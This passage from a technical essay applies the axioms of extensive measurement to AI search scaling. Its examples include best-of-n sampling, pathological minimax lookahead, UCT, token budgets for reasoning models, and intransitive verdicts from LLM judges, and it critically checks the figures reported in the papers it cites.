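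One chapter from each proofreader gives a total of +1, which ranks below one chapter from the careful proofreader alone, so positivity fails. Monotonicity holds, because adding the same contribution to two totals never changes which is larger. The number of corrections would be a misleading proxy score, since the careless proofreader's two mistakes would count as work done.

Suppose the careful proofreader does five chapters and the careless one does the next five. The running total rises to 15 and then falls to 5. This looks like the curve that refuted monotonicity for best-of-n, but a signed scale fits it exactly. The same could happen in any experiment that starts with the best source of candidates and turns to worse ones as the search grows. One has to check that the later units are copies of the earlier ones before concluding from a turning point that monotonicity fails.

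In this example, unlike in most searches, every total also has an opposite that some combination of chapters can supply. For instance, two careful chapters and three careless ones cancel, since 6 − 6 = 0. The careless proofreader's chapters still contain errors, but the contributions to the ranking cancel. Once tied combinations count as one element, Hölder's theorem for groups applies. *Ordered groups and topology* (2015) gives a version that assumes only that the ranking survives additions on one side. Together with the Archimedean condition, this implies that the ranking survives additions on the other side as well, that the order of combining makes no difference, and that the elements fit into the real numbers under addition. The careless proofreader's chapters alone have no opposites, so that case requires a theorem such as Binder's.

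Monotonicity can also fail when no addition makes the outcome worse. Suppose someone has lost a ring at one of 20 numbered sites, each equally likely, and three teams can search for it. The first team covers sites 1–10, the second covers 12–19 and the third covers 2–11. The true outcome is the number of different sites covered, which is proportional to the chance of finding the ring.

| Teams searching | Sites covered | Number of sites |
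|---|---|---|
| First | 1–10 | 10 |
| Second | 12–19 | 8 |
| First and third | 1–11 | 11 |
| Second and third | 2–19 | 18 |

Alone, the first team covers 10 sites and the second covers 8. When the third team joins each of them, the ranking reverses, with the first pair covering 11 sites and the second pair 18. This violates monotonicity, so no additive scale fits, even one that allows negative values. Positivity still holds as long as no team searches its own sites again, because each combination of different teams covers more sites than either of its parts, and all three together cover 19.

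The ranking reverses because the third team's finds overlap with the first team's. The third team adds only one new site to the first team's ten, but ten new sites to the second team's eight. Diminishing returns don't reverse rankings when the units are identical, but when searches differ, they can do so by sharply reducing what the same addition contributes to one search and not to another. An employer who uses two recruitment agencies with nearly the same list of applicants faces the same problem.

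Probability theory avoids this problem by limiting what can be added. Narens and Luce treat the union of two events as concatenation only when the events can't both happen. Luce and Suppes describe this as close to extensive measurement but not identical, because some pairs have no concatenation. Under a similar rule for the ring, the first and third teams would not count as a combination. The number of sites would then add correctly for the first and second teams (10 + 8 = 18) and for the second and third (8 + 10 = 18), but the scale would assign no value to combinations of teams whose areas overlap.

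### Isolated failures and plateaus

Positivity is a claim about all pairs, so one counterexample refutes it. Refuting it is much weaker than showing that search never helps. Positivity fails when results get worse from the first added candidate, but it also fails in the fake-candidate model, where adding a candidate helps eight times in a row before it stops helping, and the best search gives an average two thirds higher than a single candidate does.

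If the units are identical and monotonicity holds, the two claims are equivalent. If n + 1 units do worse than n for some n, then two units must do worse than one, because the proof above rules out a drop whenever two units do at least as well as one. It also follows that no extra unit ever helps. Someone who sees one drop and concludes that searching was useless from the beginning is therefore assuming monotonicity. Comparing two units with one would test that assumption.

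The wording of positivity also matters. Narens and Luce require every combination to rank above both of its parts, while Luce and Suppes compare only two copies of a thing with one. Binder shows that the two wordings are equivalent if the strict form of monotonicity holds. Without monotonicity they can disagree. With one fake in 100, a search of 6 passes the test of two copies, because 12 candidates average 0.818 and 6 average 0.807. But pooling those 6 with a search of 20 lowers the average from 0.779 to 0.742, which a test that only doubles small searches would miss.

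Positivity can also fail on a plateau, where more search stops helping but doesn't make results worse. Suppose a drawer holds five keys, one of which opens a door, and a search of size n tries n different keys, or all five if n is greater than five. The chance of success is 20% when n is one and 100% when n is five, and it stays at 100% for any larger n. Positivity fails because pooling two searches of size five gives no better chance of success than one of them alone.

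On this plateau, monotonicity holds in its one-way wording but fails in the two-way wording that an additive scale needs. Three keys beat two, but adding three to each side gives six and five, which tie. Someone using the one-way wording would conclude that only positivity had failed and wrongly expect a signed scale to exist. A capped scale does work if it assigns each search the smaller of n and 5 and counts any sum above 5 as 5.

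Under monotonicity, a plateau must also last. If two neighbouring sizes tie, even the weaker wording requires them to still tie after any equal addition, so the curve must stay flat from there on. In the fake-candidate model, sizes 9 and 10 tie and the average is lower at 11, which refutes monotonicity even without the earlier rise. A rise that pauses and then resumes would also refute it.

Best-of-n with independent draws from an unlimited source can't produce a true plateau after a rise. If f(n) equalled a constant c for every n beyond some point, the difference r(u) − c would average to zero when weighted by every sufficiently high power of u. A bounded function can do that only if it is zero at practically every percentile, so r(u) would equal c at those percentiles and the curve would have been flat from the first candidate. An average that seems to have levelled off after rising is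 therefore still changing slowly or about to change. If it is still rising, as n/(n + 1) does while approaching 1, it breaks neither axiom.

### From pattern to axiom

The table uses monotonicity in both directions and an Archimedean condition that permits negative values. For nesting, the unit contains at least two candidates.

| Pattern | Failed axiom | Surviving scale |
|---|---|---|
| Identical units, steady rise | none | additive and positive: n for pooling, log n for nesting |
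| Identical units, steady fall | positivity | signed: −n for pooling, −log n for nesting |
| Identical units, no change from the start | positivity | additive, but every search gets zero |
| Identical units, at least one rise and one fall | positivity and monotonicity | ranking only; an additive scale may remain for a shorter range or a larger unit |
| Identical units, rise and then a lasting plateau | positivity and monotonicity | ranking, with addition up to a cap under pooling |
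| Unlike searches with fixed positive and negative contributions | positivity | signed |
| Unlike searches that overlap and change places, with no drop | monotonicity | ranking; additive only for searches that don't overlap |

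## Do deeper game search and longer reasoning fail in the same way?

Best-of-n draws its candidates independently, but in many searches each step builds on the last. A chess program searches more by looking further ahead, and a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out its working before it answers) does so by writing for longer. Both can do worse with more search, but their curves differ. In one much-studied board game, accuracy falls as the program looks deeper, then jumps to 100% once it searches to the end of the game. In reasoning models, accuracy usually rises with longer working and sometimes dips afterwards. Both curves change direction, so both violate monotonicity as well as positivity, provided that amounts of search can be combined. Depths of game search can be combined, but whether amounts of reasoning can be depends on what happens where two stretches of working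 meet.

### How looking ahead can multiply errors

A program that can't search to the end of a game looks ahead a fixed number of moves, called the depth. It scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a rule that estimates how good a position is, for instance by counting pieces. It then works backwards by minimax, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that can follow it if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.

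*The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) includes a 1980 model in which this procedure makes the scores less reliable. Every position offers b moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. It is lost only if all b moves lead to positions won for the opponent. The share k of lost positions stays the same at every level if k = (1 − k)ᵇ. The evaluation function mislabels a small share p of positions.

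In a lost position, a mistake about any of the b successors makes the position look won, so the chance of error is about b × p. A won position with exactly one winning move looks lost if the evaluation function gets that move wrong, which has a chance of p. With two or more winning moves, a single mistake does no harm. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives an error rate, one level up, of

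p × bk/(1 − k).

With two moves per position, k is about 0.38 and each level multiplies the error rate by 1.24. With 40 moves, the factor is 2.82, so an error rate of 0.1% grows to about 2.2% in three levels.

This contradicted experience, since chess programs had improved by searching deeper. Beal found that the model left out a feature of real games, in which the positions that can follow a given position tend to be alike. If all of them are lost for the opponent, every move wins, so one mistake doesn't matter. In a revised model with 16 moves per position, looking ahead reduces errors when more than about 30% of these groups of next positions are forced to be all alike. For the chess ending of king and pawn against king, Beal estimated the share at 70% to 80%.

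### A game in which accuracy falls and then recovers

In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) studied a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. Each square of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. Whoever moves last wins if that square holds a 1. The evaluation function counts the 1s.

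Nau set the share of 1s at about 38%, which gives both sides a reasonable chance, and calculated how often a program finds the winning move when only one of its two moves wins. Guessing would succeed half the time. With 15 moves left, the results were:

| Depth | Correct move (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 56.8 |
| 7 | 55.5 |
| 10 | 53.8 |
| 12 | 55.5 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 14 | 100 |
| 15 | 100 |

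Accuracy falls with each added level of search until depth 10, then rises slightly, and is no better than guessing at depth 13. At depth 14, only two squares remain at the end of each line of play. The last player wins if either square holds a 1, so counting the 1s shows who wins, and the program makes no mistakes.

Deeper searches do worse even though they use better estimates. Choosing by the count alone is right 58.8% of the time with 15 moves left and 94.7% with three left, so a poor evaluation function doesn't explain the decline. Nau suspected that the decline occurs because neighbouring positions are independent. In a variant with the same board, moves and evaluation function, each move raises or lowers a position's strength by 1, and a final square holds a 1 if its total is positive, which makes neighbouring positions similar. In simulations of this variant with 14 moves left, accuracy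 rose from 87.7% at depth 1 to 98.1% at depth 12 and 100% at depth 13.

Depths can be concatenated. If a program looks three moves ahead and scores each position it reaches by looking four moves further, the result is a minimax search of depth seven. When several depths are combined, the way they are grouped makes no difference. With two moves per position, searches of depth three and four reach 8 and 16 final positions, and the combined search reaches 8 × 16 = 128. Depth therefore acts as a logarithmic scale for the number of final positions, as log n does for nested searches.

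The turning-point proof therefore applies. In Pearl's game, depth 2 does worse than depth 1. If monotonicity held, accuracy could never rise at greater depths, but it later jumps to 100%, so monotonicity fails. For a program that never searched beyond depth 10, only positivity would fail, and minus the depth would serve as a signed scale. Even the well-behaved variant eventually breaks positivity, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and searching past the end of the game adds nothing.

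### When games mislead a deeper search

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought together several explanations of this decline in *When is it better not to look ahead?* *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises their finding that the decline is worst when positions offer many moves, when neighbouring positions differ in value, and when the evaluation function has few distinct values. For example, a function that can only return "good" or "bad" leaves many moves tied, and the program has to pick among them arbitrarily.

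Nau and colleagues also found situations in which looking ahead hurts in two chess endings, a modified form of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle. So the effect occurs outside invented games too, but only in particular situations.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, has the same weakness. This method adds positions to its tree one at a time. The version they tested, UCT, favours moves that have done well so far but keeps returning to less-tried ones, and an adjustable constant sets how much it explores. UCT scores a move by averaging the evaluations of all the positions below it, whereas minimax takes the highest or lowest.

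Their artificial games were 50 moves deep, so the searches rarely reached the end. In a won position, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. The evaluations came from the scores the chess program Stockfish gives won and lost positions. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games, ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions, and compared its accuracy at each budget with its accuracy at 10 positions.

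At a critical rate of 1, accuracy declined with more search regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, it declined mainly when positions had many possible moves and UCT explored heavily. At 0.5, accuracy barely declined.

Averaging explains much of this. For a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position, the table gives the share of positions that are won for the searching player, with levels counted below each of that player's two possible moves.

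| Levels below the move | After the right move (%) | After the wrong move (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 31.25 | 6.25 |

The gap between the moves halves with each level, while the number of positions doubles. Doubling the positions divides the random error in their average evaluation by only √2, or about 1.4, so the gap shrinks faster than the error. Nguyen and Ramanujan found a decline under heavy exploration even when they gave UCT the true value of every position.

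UCT runs are easy to concatenate, because saving the tree after 1,000 positions and searching 1,000 more gives the same result as one run of 2,000. Accuracy below the level at 10 positions therefore violates positivity. Monotonicity also fails if accuracy recovers, and in principle it must recover, since a 2006 proof shows that UCT finds the best move in the limit. Recovery may take far more search than is practical, because in the worst case the search needed grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the game.

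It is less clear whether this happens in chess. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had critical rates above 0.9, but the rate varies within a chess game, and they held it constant in their own games. On small versions of Pearl's game, more search made UCT little or no worse, so a game in which deeper search hurts minimax may not have the same effect on UCT.

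### Setting the length of a model's reasoning

Longer reasoning has no equivalent to reaching the end of a game, where more search makes the answer certain. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, R1-32B and s1-32B. They used a technique called budget forcing to fix the length of the working in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the limit, they made it answer.

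The tests included AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Budget (tokens) | R1-32B, AIME | s1-32B, AIME | R1-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 41.4 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 | 54.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 | 53.1 |

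On GPQA, accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens. The declines in these results are small and the figures have problems, so they refute positivity and monotonicity for token budgets only if taken at face value. Each model answered each of the 60 AIME problems once per budget, so accuracy can only change in steps of 1.67 points. An accuracy of 55.8% would mean 33.5 correct answers, which is impossible. The drop that follows for R1-32B is about half a problem. The drop on GPQA is about five questions out of 198, and some of those percentages are also impossible with one answer per question.

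Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right as the token budget grew. They report that harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens for R1-32B and 5,000 for s1-32B. The table for R1-32B doesn't match its description, though. It is supposed to count all flips between a given budget and 16,000 tokens, so the counts should fall as the starting budget rises, but the number of harmful flips grows from 31 to 83.

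Individual cases show more about how a model loses a correct answer. In one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had decided that it overcounted and had changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 harmful flips and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it had tried a second method and made a mistake.

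The best token budget also depended on difficulty. On MATH-500, whose problems have difficulty ratings, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. A large unit can hide the point where accuracy starts to fall, as it can with batches of job applicants. Units of 2,000 tokens would miss the early rise in accuracy on the easiest problems but not on the hardest.

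### Right answers lost along the way

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason about images and text. They cut off each model's working after every step and made it answer from what it had written so far. This compares shorter and longer reasoning on the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the difference. On MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the model VL-Rethinker got 63.0% right with its full working. Stopping each time at the first correct answer would have raised this to 76.7%. The difference is the 13.7% of questions on which the model reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one.

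That gap overstates the harm of longer reasoning, because only someone with the answer key could choose those stopping points. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options after each of ten steps. Its accuracy is 25% at every length, but the chance that at least one of the ten guesses is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Stopping at the first correct guess would therefore raise accuracy to 94%, even though the length of reasoning has no effect on accuracy in this example.

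Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost right answers on 24% of free-form questions but only 11% of multiple-choice ones, where lucky guesses should be most common. Guessing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

Flips alone don't break either axiom, because the ranking uses average outcomes. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the model R1-VL lost a right answer on 15.7% of problems. Its accuracy still rose from 26.2% with no working to 52.8% with full working, so this comparison gives no evidence against positivity.

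### Sorting answers by their length

In other studies, the models choose how long to reason, and the researchers compare the accuracy of short and long answers afterwards. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, did this for eight models on AIME and GPQA, dividing each model's answers at its median length. Three of the models show how much the pattern varies (accuracy in per cent):

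| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |

Long answers did worse on easy problems for all three models, but better on hard problems for two of them. Hard problems tend to cause both long working and errors, so a link between the two doesn't show that cutting DeepSeek-R1's working short would improve its answers.

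Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, however long it reasons. If 80% of its short answers and 20% of its long ones are to easy problems, the short answers are right 78% of the time (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30) and the long ones 42%. The long answers are less accurate only because more of them are to hard problems. The comparison doesn't show what happens when search is added on the same problem, so it tests neither positivity nor monotonicity.

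Agarwal and colleagues recognise this and use only problems that produced both short and long answers. That reduces the distortion, but within the easy half and the hard half, the harder problems can still supply more of the long answers. Even comparing repeated answers to a single problem doesn't show that length causes errors, because a model that takes a wrong turn may write more while trying to recover, in which case the error causes the length.

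Zhou and colleagues found that when R1-32B's reasoning length wasn't forced, its accuracy fell from 54.2% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000–16,000. Accuracy fell in much the same way with forced lengths, so they conclude that budget forcing didn't create the decline. The same objection applies here. Harder problems could cause the decline at unforced lengths and forcing could cause the other, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

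Misleading material in the prompt creates a similar difficulty. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to prompts, such as irrelevant documents, old chats or text that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. The last kind reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76.0% to 41.4%, but GPT-OSS-120B's only from 93.0% to 90.0%. These drops came from changing the task, without adding search.

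Lee and colleagues also report that, with distractors present, accuracy declined as models used more reasoning tokens. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to build on misleading text. But an especially confusing distractor could also lengthen the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer, without the length causing the error. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the distractor fixed and control the reasoning length.

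### Is 2,000 tokens and then 2,000 more the same as 4,000?

A language model chooses each token based on the text so far. If it is paused after 2,000 tokens and then continues from the same text for another 2,000, the result is the same as one run of 4,000. Budgets combined this way add, and how they are grouped makes no difference. A turning point, where more tokens start to give worse results, therefore violates monotonicity for budgets.

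The second 2,000 tokens differ from the first, however, because they start from what the first produced. When later units differ from earlier ones, a total can rise and fall without violating monotonicity, as it did with the careful and careless proofreaders. The refutation therefore concerns the budget an experimenter sets, and doesn't show whether separate stretches of reasoning have fixed values that add.

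Running the model twice from the original question, with 2,000 tokens each time, would give true copies. But it would also give two answers, so something must choose between them, and the operation becomes pooling, as in best-of-n. This isn't equivalent to one run of 4,000 tokens. If a problem needs 3,000 tokens of connected reasoning, the long run may solve it while both short runs stop too early.

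Budget forcing differs further if the experimenter adds "Wait" where one round joins the next. Two rounds of 2,000 tokens then include a prompt to reconsider that an uninterrupted run of 4,000 may lack. Associativity can still hold, because three rounds contain two joins however they are grouped. But a total of 4,000 tokens can now come from two different searches, so the outcome no longer depends only on the number of tokens, and the natural unit is the round.

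The same number of added rounds of reasoning can also help or harm depending on what the model keeps from earlier rounds. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) made two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 think for many extra rounds. With ordinary budget forcing, average accuracy over five tasks rose at first, then fell as the models began to repeat themselves. A second method let the model look back only at the question, its first round of thought and the shortest later round. Accuracy then stayed stable over a wide range of rounds and exceeded the peak under budget forcing.

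Some joining rules break associativity. Metel and colleagues describe InftyThink, a method in which a model summarises its working after each round and continues from the question and the summary. Suppose a rule of this kind joins any two pieces of working, x and y, by compressing them into a one-page summary with half a page for each. The content of x then ends up with a quarter of a page in (x∘y)∘z but half a page in x∘(y∘z). If x contains the crucial step, the first grouping may lose it while the second may lead to the right answer.

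Under such a rule, "four copies" of a piece of working is ambiguous, because different ways of grouping the copies give different results. The turning-point proof requires that only the number of copies matter, so it doesn't apply, and a decline in accuracy would not show that monotonicity had failed. An experimenter would first have to compare different groupings of the same pieces and check whether two joined runs of 2,000 tokens do as well on average as one run of 4,000.

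## When is the ranking of outcomes itself at fault?

The experiments on game search and reasoning rank searches by one number, such as the share of correct answers. Such a ranking always satisfies weak order, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. The decline in the fake-candidate model is evidence against positivity and monotonicity, but no decline in an average can be evidence against weak order.

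Conversely, Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that if the options are finite or countable, assigning each option a number can reproduce any transitive ranking that compares every pair. Search sizes are countable, so weak order fails for them only when no assignment of one number to each size can reproduce the ranking. That can happen when several criteria matter, when searches compete in pairs, or when small differences go undetected.

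### When more search helps one task and hurts another

Suppose an employer uses a test to hire a shop assistant, who will take stock and serve customers. The table gives the new assistant's average score on each task, then the combined score when stocktaking gets a quarter, half or three quarters of the weight.

| Applicants | Stocktaking | Serving | Weight ¼ | Weight ½ | Weight ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
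| 1 | 50 | 60 | 57.5 | 55 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 58 | 68 | 65.5 | 63 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 68 | 58 | 60.5 | 63 | 65.5 |
| 16 | 70 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| 32 | 66 | 40 | 46.5 | 53 | 59.5 |

Without weights, the employer can rank searches by dominance, which puts one search above another only if it does at least as well on both tasks and better on one. Dominance ranks only 4 of the 15 pairs. For instance, it ranks searching two applicants above searching one, but it doesn't rank two against eight, because each does better on a different task. We can't treat unranked pairs as ties either. Dominance doesn't rank eight against one or two, so if unranked pairs were ties, one and two would both tie with eight and therefore with each other, but two ranks above one.

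A weighted score is a single number, so it ranks all six searches. The weights also determine where the peak lies. It is at two, four or eight applicants for the weights in the table, and at sixteen if stocktaking gets more than 80% of the weight. The scores don't show which weights are right. A benchmark average also involves a choice of weights, because easy and hard problems count in proportion to how many of each there are. That choice can move the peak, since the best token budget can differ between easy and hard problems.

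Positivity and monotonicity fail here however the two tasks are weighted. Considering two applicants gives better results on both tasks than considering one, and considering 32 gives worse results on both than considering 16, so every weighted score rises and later falls. If stocktaking instead improved throughout and serving got steadily worse, which axioms fail would depend on the weights. Neither would fail if all the weight were on stocktaking, and only positivity would fail if it were all on serving.

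Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) report a conflict of this kind in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They asked 14 reasoning models factual questions, without access to outside sources, and told most of them to answer only when sure. On the SimpleQA question set, raising the budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased its correct answers by more than 6 percentage points. Larger budgets also increased its wrong answers by more than 5 points. Both can rise because the model declines fewer questions. For another model, gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at lower effort.

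Plain accuracy scores both a wrong answer and a refusal as zero, which hides the conflict. If correct answers rose by exactly 6 points and wrong ones by 5, the larger budget would be better only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than 1.2 times the reward for a correct one. Someone asking about medicines might set that penalty far higher than someone preparing for a quiz.

Best-of-n can produce the same conflict. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) had a small language model continue film reviews and trained a proxy that could also reject every candidate as not good enough. They measured the true outcome with a separate model that rates how positive a text is. As n went from 1 to 32, the average true outcome rose, but the number of unacceptable reviews that the proxy accepted also rose, from 104 to 210. Rho and Lee report a total of 1,000 prompts and say that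 88% of the accepted reviews at n = 32 were acceptable. Those two figures can't both be right, because if 210 reviews were the unacceptable 12%, the proxy must have accepted 1,750. The doubling is more believable than any rate computed from the total.

### When each search beats the next

Another way to rank two searches is to run both many times and see which gives the better result more often. Suppose three searches each have three equally likely outcomes:

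- the first gives 2, 4 or 9;
- the second gives 1, 6 or 8;
- the third gives 3, 5 or 7.

The first beats the second with probability 5/9, because 9 beats all three of the second's outcomes, while 2 and 4 each beat only the 1. The second beats the third with the same probability, because 8 beats all three of the third's outcomes and 6 beats 3 and 5. But the third also beats the first with probability 5/9, because 7 and 5 each beat 2 and 4, and 3 beats 2. The ranking is a cycle, so it can't be reproduced by assigning a number to each of the three.

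All three searches average 5, so ranking them by average gives a three-way tie, which satisfies weak order. The two rankings disagree because counting wins ignores margins. If the first search gives 9 and the third gives 3, the first gets one win, the same as it would for 3 against 2.

Measuring every search against one fixed opponent also gives each search a single number, but the ranking depends on the opponent. Against the first search, the third does best and the second worst. Against the second search, the first does best and the third worst.

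### How often language-model judges go in circles

Researchers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better. If its verdicts form cycles, a ranking of searches that relies on them may too. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took three models' answers to the same instruction and had a judge compare each pair in both orders. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare summaries. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared every pair of 80 responses from political science research, and 639 of the 82,160 groups of three formed cycles.

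| Source | Judge | Groups of three that violate transitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9 |
| Gupta and Kumar, for coherence | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 |
| Gupta and Kumar, for coherence | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4 |
| Gupta and Kumar, for coherence | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2 |
| Gupta and Kumar, for coherence | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1 |
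| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3 |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8 |

A judge that tossed a coin would produce cycles in 25% of groups, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on three pairs are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to that. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity most often when the three models were about equally good, and sometimes did so even when the order of the answers made no difference. The rates for long answers may be too high to compare with the others, because that study treats some groups without a cycle as untestable.

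A low average rate of cycles can hide documents with many cycles. Gupta and Kumar used 30 documents with eight summaries each, which gives 56 groups of three summaries per document. When the judges compared summaries for coherence, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. On the worst document, Mistral-Small's verdicts contained 17 cycles, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20.

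Counting cycles doesn't require checking every group. Every group of three without a cycle has exactly one member that beats the other two. If there are n answers and answer i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of cycles is therefore

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

Suppose a judge ranks eight answers consistently, except that the last beats the first. The answers then have 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, and the number of three-answer cycles is T = 56 − 50 = 6. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the coefficient of consistency, 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest possible number of such cycles. Here the coefficient is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7.

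Other measures give very different figures for the same verdicts. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a cycle of any length. In the example with eight answers, that share would be 100%, although only 11% of the groups of three are cycles.

The coefficient also can't show that a ranking is reliable. A judge that used a new random ranking for each run, and applied it consistently within that run, would never produce a cycle. When Pokharel and colleagues had models set priorities for emergency patients and homeless households, Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

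Averaging can remove cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. Even so, when they ranked the models by win rate against one fixed opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank for every choice of opponent.

Cycles can also arise when a model mixes several consistent rankings. If it uses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B equally often, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven models and four tasks, including comparing city populations. They found more inconsistency than random errors around a single ranking would produce, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

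Their test is stricter than a search for cycles. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C at least as often as the winner did in the more lopsided of those two pairs. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time, the choices fail the test but contain no cycle. The mixture also can't explain everything, since it consisted of a single ranking in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The data do contain real cycles, however. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) likewise reports that models' choices between moral violations often fit no ranking.

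### Differences too small to detect

Suppose an experimenter can detect only differences of more than 0.02 in the average true outcome. In the fake-candidate model, searches of five, six and nine candidates average 0.792, 0.807 and 0.822. The experimenter can't distinguish five from six, or six from nine, but can tell that nine is better than five. If undetectable differences count as ties, the ties are not transitive, so the experimenter's ranking violates weak order, although the ranking by the underlying averages satisfies it.

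An experimenter who compared only neighbouring search sizes would miss the decline. From five candidates on, each extra candidate changes the average by less than 0.02, so the curve would look flat, even though a search of 100 candidates averages 0.362, less than half the peak.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, introduced the semiorder to describe comparisons like these. For a finite collection, a semiorder is a ranking that fits the following rule for some number u and some fixed threshold:

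x ranks above y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + threshold.

Otherwise x and y tie. Ties need not be transitive, but "ranks above" is, because two differences that each exceed the threshold add up to a difference that also exceeds it.

Measurement is harder with a semiorder because measuring relies on copies, and a rod that seems to match another may be slightly longer. Krantz (1967) proved in *Extensive Measurement in Semiorders* that extensive measurement is still possible if further axioms hold. A finite number of comparisons gives approximate values with error bounds, and with more comparisons these values converge to an exact scale that is unique except for its unit.

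Insensitive comparisons can still give good values. Suppose a pan balance tips only when one side is more than 5% heavier, and an object weighing 100 grams is compared with a pile of one-gram weights. The balance tips towards the object when the pile has 95 weights or fewer, and towards the pile when it has 106 or more. It stays level in between, so no single comparison gives the object's weight, but the two ends of the level range place it near 100 grams.

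*Extensive Measurement Without an Order Relation* (Holman, 1974) builds an additive scale from judgements of whether two objects seem the same or different, without using which is greater. Its axioms imply that whether two objects seem the same depends only on the ratio of their values. A search with a turning point breaks that rule. In the worked example of Gao and colleagues' curve, ten candidates do as well as about 7,500, while 147 do better than either. On an additive scale of search size, ten candidates could not seem the same as 7,500 but different from 147.

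A threshold on one criterion can turn failed ties into a full cycle. Tversky describes an employer who prefers the more intelligent applicant, but treats small differences in test scores as unreliable and then goes by experience. Say that differences of up to 3 points don't count:

| Applicant | Intelligence score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 106 | 6 |
| Y | 109 | 4 |
| Z | 112 | 2 |

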